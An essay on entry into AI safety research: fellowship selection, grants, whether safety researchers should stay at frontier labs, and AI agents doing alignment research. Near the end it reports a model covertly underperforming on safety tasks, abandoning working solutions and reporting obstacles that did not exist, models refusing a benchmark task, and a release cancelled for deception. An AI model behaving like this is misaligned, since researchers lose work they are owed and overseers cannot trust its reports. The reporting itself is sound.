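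Language models made most of the rejections. One screened out applicants who were clearly below the minimum standard, and others scored the remaining applications, so 635 of the 1,000 applicants would be rejected before a mentor read anything they had written. If only 5% of the 943 people without an offer entered the field by another route, they would outnumber the 43 who came through MATS.

Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on a MATS application that ended without an offer, including 13 hours on questions from particular mentors. If each of the 365 applicants who reached mentors spent that long, they would together spend about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work, competing for 57 places.

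At Anthropic's reported acceptance rate, 1,000 applicants would produce 16 fellows, about six of whom would end up working for the company.

### Mentors and jobs

MATS's summer 2026 cohort had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. A mentor who gives each fellow four hours a week spends a tenth of a normal working week on each, so even willing researchers can take only a few before the fellows or their own research suffers.

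MATS's main difficulty is finding researchers who can guide a project well and whose recommendation an employer will trust, rather than finding people willing to mentor. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, by a MATS organiser, reports that the programme accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Many of these researchers work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so when one of these companies needs its alignment staff for a new model, it can shrink the next cohort without intending to.

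In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of three years of writing on hiring in the field, Weronika Żurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so the supply of mentors is not the only limit on places. Some fellowships probably leave places empty because too few applicants meet their minimum standard. She also thinks selection is unreliable enough that fellowships reject some promising people more or less at random.

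After a fellowship, the number of jobs becomes the tighter limit on entry. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. The whole field had an estimated 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, though that was probably an undercount. Some people also complete more than one fellowship, but employers would still have to grow extremely fast to hire most of the graduates.

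Alignment organisations have enough applicants. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations lacked senior people to supervise new staff, so they hired people who needed little supervision. Junior researchers then missed the experience that would have made them senior, which kept supervisors scarce. Money alone can't quickly break this cycle. A few large organisations did have spare supervisors, but internal headcount limits restricted their hiring.

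Some interviewees said a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or only under close supervision. They also expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI took over more of the programming.

Experience in another profession doesn't guarantee an easier entry. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to move into the field. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire, and several screened candidates for attendance at the community's events or familiarity with its vocabulary. Most of the job-seekers interviewed came forward after an earlier article on the subject,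 so people with bad experiences may be over-represented.

Many fellows who finish without a job look for another fellowship. The Counterfactual, a blog, calls this "fellowship-hopping" and proposes that programmes hire staff solely to place graduates in jobs. MATS instead gives over 80% of its fellows a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which may be long enough to show independence. It also offers a residency for up to 30 researchers a year who want to pursue their own questions, with salaries of $155,000 to $285,000. Extensions keep graduates in research, but they still need jobs when the funding ends.

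A doctorate gives new researchers several years to build a research record, but one specialist funder, the Future of Life Institute, has paused its PhD fellowship while it reassesses the programme.

### The cost of experiments

Anthropic's computing allowance of about $15,000 a month totals about $60,000 over a four-month fellowship, nearly as much as the fellow's own pay. Without a fellowship, a $20,000 grant would cover about 40 days of computing at that rate and leave nothing for living expenses. Many useful experiments on small open-weight models cost far less, but newcomers who can afford only those will find it harder to study behaviour that appears mainly in large models. Cheaper access to research tools brought new people into mouse genetics, and computing allowances may do the same for alignment research.

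### Location

Location is a harder barrier to remove with a grant. MATS is based mainly in Berkeley and London, LASR Labs in London and Astra in Berkeley. MATS will pay for an American visa if a fellow needs one. Anthropic accepts remote fellows only in Britain, the United States and Canada, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, so an engineer in Nairobi would have to move to take part. OpenAI allows remote work, and its fellows can also use an office in Berkeley alongside people from other programmes.

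Moving for three months is difficult for anyone with children or a job to return to. People who don't move also miss the informal contact through which researchers learn who is good, and employers rely heavily on that knowledge.

### References and past papers

MATS's interviewees gave more weight to the word of a researcher they knew than to a degree, an interview or even a publication. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* shows a similar pattern in the programme's own admissions, where mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, but only 7.2% of those who did not. Newcomers find it harder to get their first place because they have not yet had one in which to earn such a reference.

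This gap exists partly because applicants with well-placed referees have usually done relevant work already. The advantage was much smaller among empirical-track applicants who reached mentors. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant, someone who knew only whether each had such a referee could pick the ranked one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Experience in the wrong subject counts against applicants more directly. For its empirical track in summer 2026, MATS calculated

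score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

It multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an area adjacent to the mentors' work, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. If two applicants would otherwise get 8 out of 10 for everything, the one with directly relevant experience scores 8 overall and the one from a distant field scores 6.4. Even a 10 for research would raise the second applicant only to 7.0. This is reasonable if a mentor has 12 weeks and needs someone who can start at once, but it works against applicants trying to bring in methods from distant fields.

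Past papers also matter. MATS (2026) analysed several years of applications and found that a publication record was the most consistent signal. Newcomers want fellowships partly so that they can write papers, but three months may not be enough to produce one. At the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of its scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment.

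### Grants for individuals and founders

People who don't get a fellowship, or don't want one, can apply for money to work alone or start something. The main routes in November 2026, with details mostly from Manifund's bulletin, were:

| Source | Size of grant | Typical time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | Generally $20,000 to $200,000 | 12 days |
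| BlueDot Seed Grants, for new projects | $20,000 to $200,000 | 4 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, longer at present |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants | No fixed size | Faster than its main funding round |
| Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind | $200,000 to more than $200 million | Not stated |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for approving fast grants. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. An applicant with an unusual proposal needs to convince only one of the 40, and so should have a better chance than with a committee. But applicants also usually need a fast grant to be considered for larger sums, since over 95% of the applications that the fund evaluated in past rounds had received one.

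Individuals could also apply to the Long-Term Future Fund until it closed in August 2026. EA Funds reports that the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head explained that other funders had entered the field and that the managers had other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, had also created legal complications for the charity that housed the fund.

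The fund's closure mattered less than it might have, because its recorded giving had already fallen from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which opened with about $1 million. Individuals can apply to the new fund at any time without an introduction, but it had not published any grants by November.

BlueDot has become much more important to people changing careers. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, ran its own programme for them until September 2026, when it handed the work to BlueDot. The two had judged applications together since May, though Coefficient made the final decisions. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* describes funding for full-time work, along with regular advice and introductions to people in the field. The introductions could help someone with no contacts more than the money does. By November,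 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, not counting its Seed Grants, for which it publishes no total.

BlueDot may now teach newcomers, fund them and introduce them to contacts, so its judgement influences several stages of a career. Nearly half of the rejection letters collected for the post on fellowship applicants also recommended BlueDot, which is little help to people who have already taken its courses.

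Open calls attract far more proposals than they can fund. The initiative grantmaking.ai divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants. Its success rate of 5.7% is the same as for MATS.

Founders who need more funding can apply to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which launched on 9 September 2026. It offers $2 million to $20 million to groups that are getting established, an amount between Coefficient's starting grants and its largest ones. There is no deadline, and Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or seem to be AI-generated.

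New organisations could ease the shortage of jobs, but a senior researcher who leaves to found one may have less time for mentoring, at least at first. Tailwind also includes a list of initiatives that Coefficient wants founders to take on. EA Funds argues that funders who start from their own view of what should exist are good at funding ideas they already know about, while open applications turn up projects nobody thought to ask for. If so, small unrestricted grants remain important even when a much richer funder is looking for founders.

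### New people, familiar questions

Anthropic openly uses its fellowship programme to recruit for the company. Mentors pitch projects related to the company's priorities, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. The programme also admits people whom a conventional research employer might reject. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning, and past fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Some of the fellows' work is useful outside the company. One group released tools that any researcher can use to trace the steps a supported model takes towards an answer.

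MATS spreads its fellows among many employers and research agendas, and about 10% of its first 446 fellows helped found organisations, including Apollo Research. But it mostly trains what it calls Iterators, who run experiments within an established line of research, rather than Connectors, who create new lines. The share of Connectors in each cohort seems to have fallen as the programme grew, though their number has generally risen.

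Employers are asking for Iterators, so a programme that wants its fellows to find jobs has good reason to train them as Iterators. But most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes on more routine experiments. A fellowship that follows current demand too closely could therefore prepare people for work that will soon be in less demand.

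On balance, fellowships have done more to broaden who can enter the field than what newcomers study. Programmes that pay a living wage and don't require a doctorate remove real barriers, but mentors still supply most of the research questions.

### Training or selection?

A programme that picks 57 people out of 1,000 would have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. In the earlier example, 43 of the 57 went on to work in the field. MATS added nine researchers if 34 of those 43 would have done so anyway, and 32 if only 11 would have. The employment rate is 75% in both cases, so it doesn't show how many researchers MATS added.

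Fellowships may add even fewer researchers if the number of jobs limits the field's size. An alumnus who takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled doesn't make the field larger. The fellowship may still have helped the employer, which had months of evidence about the alumnus instead of an interview and a work test.

MATS's 2025 survey of its alumni suggests that training and evidence of ability both matter. Thirty-two people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A better résumé or reference helps employers recognise ability that a person may have had before the programme. Only 123 people responded, and successful alumni were more likely to do so.

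Selection is imprecise. The information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test strongly predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. Mentors rated only the people who had been admitted, most of whom had done well on the test, so this result doesn't show that coding ability is irrelevant.

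Imprecise selection makes it easier to compare fellows fairly with applicants who just missed out. In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants, made offers to 126 and put 63 on a waiting list. These two groups are probably much closer in ability than fellows and ordinary applicants are. If 75% of those with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list were working in the field two years later, the difference would be just statistically significant. Detecting a smaller effect would require several cohorts. However, many people on the waiting list will probably join another fellowship, so the comparison would measure what MATS adds beyond other fellowships rather than the effect of doing any fellowship at all.

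## Should safety researchers work inside the frontier developers?

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter in Transformer urging safety-minded employees to quit the frontier developers. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He accepted that they had real reasons to stay, notably access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

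Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he wrote that it now lacked time and people. He therefore had an interest in persuading readers to leave, but he could offer some of them a job.

### Who left and who stayed

A month earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic after three years of researching how to train AI models there and at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed they must win the race because no rival would be as careful.

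Other researchers had already quit with warnings. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, left in February with a letter saying that the world was in peril. Coxon's warning reached far more people. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes this largely to timing, because the break-in at Hugging Face and a run of striking AI results had already made the public more attentive.

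Two of Coxon's senior colleagues stayed at Anthropic but publicly agreed with much of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers could only nudge models towards better behaviour. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic was trying its best and the risk from present models was low. He and Coxon seem to disagree more about what an employee should do than about the danger.

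Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that people he knows face a dilemma, because less conscientious people may replace them if they quit, and they may take part in enormous harm if they stay.

David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He objected to the company's habit of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards, and wanted it to work more like a nuclear power plant. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs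 is Broken* that Robinson worries mostly about failures more ordinary than extinction. His complaint therefore does not depend on a belief that AI could cause extinction.

### What researchers can do from inside

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, by a researcher about to join a developer's safety team, cites access to unreleased models and large amounts of computing power as a main reason to join. Some work is hardly done anywhere else. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says he was joining Anthropic to help write the document describing how Claude should behave. He could not have drafted it from outside, though he could have criticised it. However, one reader of the *Reasons* post warned that a developer's systems allow bigger experiments but make small ones more of a chore.

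Insiders may also influence which models a company releases. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, reportedly said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. Outsiders had not seen the test results, so they could hardly have stopped the release. But OpenAI may also have feared embarrassment so soon after the Hugging Face break-in, so the case doesn't establish how much power its safety staff have. Robinson resigned within days of the cancellation.

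Employees have more influence when they act together. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter, which later passed 1,300 signatures, asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down, not a pause. The companies may have found the letter easy to endorse because it did not require them to stop anything.

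In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, the blogger Scott Alexander proposes that employees form organisations that could refuse dangerous work and coordinate with staff at rival companies. Employees would have to stay in their jobs to do this, since they can't strike after resigning. Benton notes that companies agreeing to restrain themselves together would risk breaking antitrust law, but Alexander argues that deals between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny.

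Another argument for working inside is that companies are more likely to use methods their own staff develop. An outsider has to persuade someone at the company to read a paper and act on it, while an insider has a manager whose job includes making that case. However, the *Reasons* post argues that most promising research agendas began elsewhere. Redwood Research, for example, pioneered AI control before developers took it up. Companies need some safety researchers who can recognise and adapt outside ideas, but the people who come up with those ideas don't have to work there.

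### What working inside can cost

One objection to taking these jobs is that alignment work may speed up the AI race. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) summarises this objection before arguing that people should take the jobs anyway. A company has to align a model well enough to release it, so better alignment methods bring the release forward, even if they would fail on superintelligence. These methods may also prevent the small accidents that would alarm governments into acting. Defenders reply that these methods could make somewhat more advanced AI safe to use, and that such AI could then speed up alignment research.

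The GPT-6.1 Astra case supports both sides. If poor alignment results stopped the release, OpenAI's tests protected the public, but anyone who improves those results will help the company release its next model sooner. That work is worthwhile if it makes the model safer, and harmful if it only teaches the model to do better on the tests.

A respected researcher can also improve a company's reputation without making its products safer. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by publishing his reservations in an essay. He gave a double-digit probability that the technology would destroy humanity's future, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. But many people who hear that he joined Anthropic will not read the essay.

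Employees' freedom to speak varies between companies. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval only for public writing about his work there, and the posts by Hubinger and Marks suggest that its staff can say alarming things in public. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. In autumn 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thinks the reasons OpenAI first gave them were probably pretexts, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that traced the dismissals to a leak investigation. OpenAI has not explained exactly what the researchers did, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified.

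When developers hire safety researchers, fewer independent experts also remain. Regulators and evaluators need people who understand frontier models but have no stake in the companies, and many of the developers' employees own shares they can rarely sell.

A company can also close a safety team. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year, and one of its leaders, Jan Leike, moved to Anthropic. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. He later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Researchers whose team is closed keep their skills and published results but lose access to the company's unreleased models, its computing power and any unpublished work. An independent group that loses its main funder can still use its unpublished work.

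### Who would take the job?

Halberstadt's main argument for staying is that refusing a job won't slow the company, because someone just as talented who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. Alexander, by contrast, thinks organised employees would have leverage because top AI researchers are nearly irreplaceable. Both could be right, since developers can easily fill a junior post but may struggle to replace the few people who know how to train the largest models.

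Even when a company can replace someone easily, that is not necessarily a reason to stay. Suppose a researcher does safety work worth 10 a year inside a developer and would do work worth 6 outside, where she has less access. The total also depends on who else would fill each post:

| Who else is available | Total if she stays | Total if she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A good replacement at the developer (8), nobody for the outside post | 10 + 0 = 10 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
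| A poor replacement at the developer (3), nobody for the outside post | 10 + 0 = 10 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| A good replacement at the developer (8), a good candidate for the outside post (5) | 10 + 5 = 15 | 8 + 6 = 14 |

Halberstadt's argument therefore holds only if the replacement would do much worse safety work. This seems doubtful when one person resigns. According to the *Reasons* post, developers' safety teams have far more applicants than places, and many of the applicants care a great deal about the risks. If hundreds of people resigned at once, the companies might run out of such applicants.

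The argument for leaving a frontier developer is stronger for senior researchers, because independent organisations are short of people who can supervise others. A junior researcher who leaves may only take a job at one of these organisations that another good applicant would have filled.

Some people reject this kind of calculation altogether. Mowshowitz argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself. On that view, saying that somebody else would build it is a poor excuse.

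### Does outside pressure need inside knowledge?

People who leave usually hope to change the companies through public opinion or law. Wiblin gives an example of public pressure having some effect. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have made it very hard for the government to stop a dangerous training run and would have overridden many state laws. Critics could object only because the draft leaked. After a public outcry, the company promised to rewrite the part on state laws, though Wiblin thinks the changes it described are too small.

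Benton similarly doubts that governments will find the will to slow AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what the newest systems can do. Former employees can help explain those capabilities, but their knowledge soon goes out of date. Outside pressure therefore depends on a steady supply of information from people who have left recently, mandatory reporting or evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic. A mass resignation would produce a lot of testimony at first but much less a year later.

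### Does the answer depend on the company and the job?

Alexander's essay *Against SURA* defends staying at the more careful companies. It opposes what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the view that companies and countries should stop building advanced AI whatever their rivals do, and that concerned employees should quit. He would prefer a global pause but thinks it unlikely. Without one, he wants the careful companies to be ahead and to employ as many safety-minded people as possible.

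Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same plan as an openly nationalistic race, because each side believes it is the good one and so must win. The *Reasons* post similarly warns that the argument for making one's own employer more powerful can't be true at every company at once.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a compromise in which a company stops its capability research, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals do not pause too. The company would need experienced alignment researchers, so mass resignations from safety teams could make the plan harder to carry out.

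Anthropic seems to offer safety researchers more support than OpenAI. Mowshowitz considers its safety culture stronger, though still inadequate. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* he reports that Amodei responded to criticism of the company's conduct by listing costly decisions, such as delaying a model called Mythos. The critic Nathan Calvin had pointed out that Anthropic's latest safety policy drops the company's commitment to slow down unilaterally if it can't show that the risks are acceptable. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but he wouldn't decide whether to work there on that basis alone, because someone can do useful safety work at a harmful company.

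The job may matter more than the employer. Coxon built new models, so by leaving he stopped contributing directly to the race. Benton left a safety team for an organisation that checks on the companies, and Robinson gave up a role in writing safety reports but gained the freedom to criticise them. For someone investigating deception in unreleased models, leaving could mean giving up the research. Halberstadt advises people who join to announce in advance what would make them resign, which would make it harder to keep lowering their standards.

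### One career and the whole field

The best choice for one researcher depends on what others have already chosen. Suppose 100 equally skilled researchers divide themselves between developers and outside organisations, and each extra person in a place adds less than the last:

value inside = 10 × √(number inside)

value outside = 6 × √(number outside)

With 90 researchers inside and 10 outside, moving one person out loses 0.53 inside and gains 0.93 outside, so Bengio's advice is right for that person. With 50 in each group, the same move loses 0.71 and gains only 0.42. The best division is about 74 inside and 26 outside, so a general call to leave would be good advice for some of these identical researchers and bad advice for others.

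The 10 and the 6 are invented, and nobody knows the real values. In the 2025 headcount, only about one in seven technical safety researchers worked at the frontier developers, which gives little reason to think outsiders are scarce. But the headcount did not measure experience, and the developers employ many of the senior people whom independent groups find hardest to hire. Carlsmith worries that Anthropic has too many of them, because they may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise the company.

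Money also draws researchers to developers, whether or not the field needs them there. One reader of the *Reasons* post thought that pay and status, more than altruism, were the main reasons for taking such jobs. Alexander estimates that good AI researchers are each worth tens of millions of dollars to the companies, far more than MATS's residency pays independent researchers.

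## Will AI systems that do research widen or narrow participation?

Good alignment researchers are expensive because few people can do the work. AI systems can now do part of it for a few dollars an hour, which could let many more people run serious experiments. But the companies with the best models and the most computing power could gain the most from cheap research labour. Whether participation widens or narrows depends partly on which kinds of research AI systems do well.

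### Fixing failures that have a benchmark

Chen and colleagues set AI agents to work on their ten alignment failures, which include deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure, starting from a shared survey of the literature. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). A separate program scored the model. The agents then read one another's findings and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers or training on benchmark data, and the program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

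Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods devised by AI agents reduced all ten alignment failures. These methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours devising a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20%.

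This comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas, while the researchers had to submit theirs without seeing a result. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 noisy measurements. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets reached similar scores.

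### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU. The 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limits, and the best expert attempt on each task became the standard:

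efficiency = GPU hours the expert needed to reach a score / GPU hours the model needed to reach it

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model's efficiency is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

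None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the result reflects the tasks as much as the models.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Models do much worse at choosing between research proposals. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model. The resulting benchmark has 92 pairs in which a researcher confidently preferred one proposal by a wide margin. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. The other models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the best models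 on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the errors were basic. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

People found the task hard too: before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with colleagues only 53% of the time. The 77% figure includes only confident judgements they made after discussion. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no such discussion. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed a proposal.

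### Why mature methods benefit first

These results suggest that agents do well when they can measure success and poorly when they have to judge what is worth doing. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a case in between by hiding the scoring method on four TasteVal tasks, so that the model had to work out for itself whether it was making progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

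Other fields show a similar split. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the research that people went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions people took but were far behind on specific approaches.

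Agents can speed up work on mature methods much more than work on immature ones, because mature methods have agreed tests. Agents could run hundreds of experiments on sycophancy in a weekend, but they have no score to improve when studying how to oversee a system more capable than any person. This difference may draw researchers towards problems that already have benchmarks.

In the post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul proposes building more safety benchmarks so that agents can do the measurable work while people study threats, design new measures and interpret surprising results. Small outside groups could build many of these benchmarks without access to an unreleased model. But developers could also train models on them. One reader of TASTE worried that Anthropic would use the benchmark to improve its models' research judgement in general, including for work that makes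 AI more capable.

### What a small grant can buy

Five agents working for 48 hours put in 240 hours between them. At published rates, that much work costs:

| Who does the work | Cost per hour | Cost of 240 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, AI usage only (Chen and colleagues) | $4 | $960 |
| Agent, including the cost of training models (Anthropic) | $22 | $5,280 |
| Human researcher, pay only (Chen and colleagues) | $150 | $36,000 |

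The $22 rate comes from Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, which describes an earlier study of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Nine agents worked on the problem for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. On one dataset, they closed 97% of the performance gap between a basic method and training on correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues published the code in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

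BlueDot's largest rapid grant, $20,000, would pay for about 900 agent-hours at that rate, enough to repeat the whole study. The same money would pay one researcher for just over three weeks. The difference is even larger in TasteVal, where an average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including GPU time. An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, and somebody still has to define the problem and check the results. But a newcomer in Nairobi could now run a project that until recently would have needed a funded team.

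Agents could also help people from other disciplines. A cryptographer with a good idea but little machine learning experience could have agents build the experiment, so the technical skills that MATS looks for in applicants may become less of a barrier.

### Why developers may gain more

A developer can buy far more AI research labour than a newcomer can. If Anthropic spends about $220 million a quarter on computing for safety, as its figures for one week in July suggest, the same money could buy 10 million agent-hours at $22 each. A newcomer with a $20,000 grant could buy about 900. That ratio of about 11,000 to 1 is far wider than the 119 to 1 ratio between Anthropic's known safety staff and a lone newcomer.

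The real gap is smaller, since Anthropic uses much of that computing power for other safety work and each additional agent probably contributes less than the last. Even so, cheap agents could help newcomers do much more research while reducing their share of the field's results.

Researchers with more money can also pay for a model to think more per experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0 generate at least 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty range included no gain, and the total cost rose by 53%. Simon Willison's weblog lists a price of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so 200,000 tokens from either model cost $10. That is affordable for ten experiments, but the tokens for ten thousand would cost $100,000.

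Developers can also use their own models before anyone else. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a company using a model three months before its release needs half as much computing power for experiments as an outsider to get the same result. With a six-month lead, it needs a quarter as much. These estimates assume that performance on TasteVal's small tasks carries over to larger research projects.

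Outsiders will still be unable to run some experiments, however cheap research labour becomes. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set brought the model's score on a simulated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. An outsider could pay to use Sonnet but couldn't get the unfinished Opus model. As labour becomes cheaper, differences between research groups will depend more on their access to models.

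#### When the model won't help

Outsiders who rely on a developer's model also depend on whether that model will do safety research. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks. Users can see a refusal, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report on underperformance that is harder to notice. OpenAI gave Astra matched programming tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the required items on the safety tasks and 16% on the others. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

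OpenAI staff had noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. Marcus Williams, who worked on the report, said there was no evidence that this was strategic. He thought Astra was probably treating the tasks as suspicious but avoiding an open refusal. Safety researchers often ask a model to write attacks or train another model to misbehave, and safety training teaches models to avoid such requests. When OpenAI removed every case in which Astra's reasoning included even brief ethical doubt, most of the difference disappeared.

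Whatever the cause, a small group could lose weeks to a model's subtle mistakes without knowing why. OpenAI could read Astra's reasoning and run controlled tests. But an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, could only report that Astra made subtle mistakes in videos about AI risk and not in work for a youth arts charity. Outsiders can protect themselves by repeating important work with another company's model.

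#### More researchers, similar ideas

Cheap AI agents may increase the number of researchers more than the range of ideas. When Chen's agents worked on sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier published work. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. If groups around the world use the same few models, many of those groups may try the same methods.

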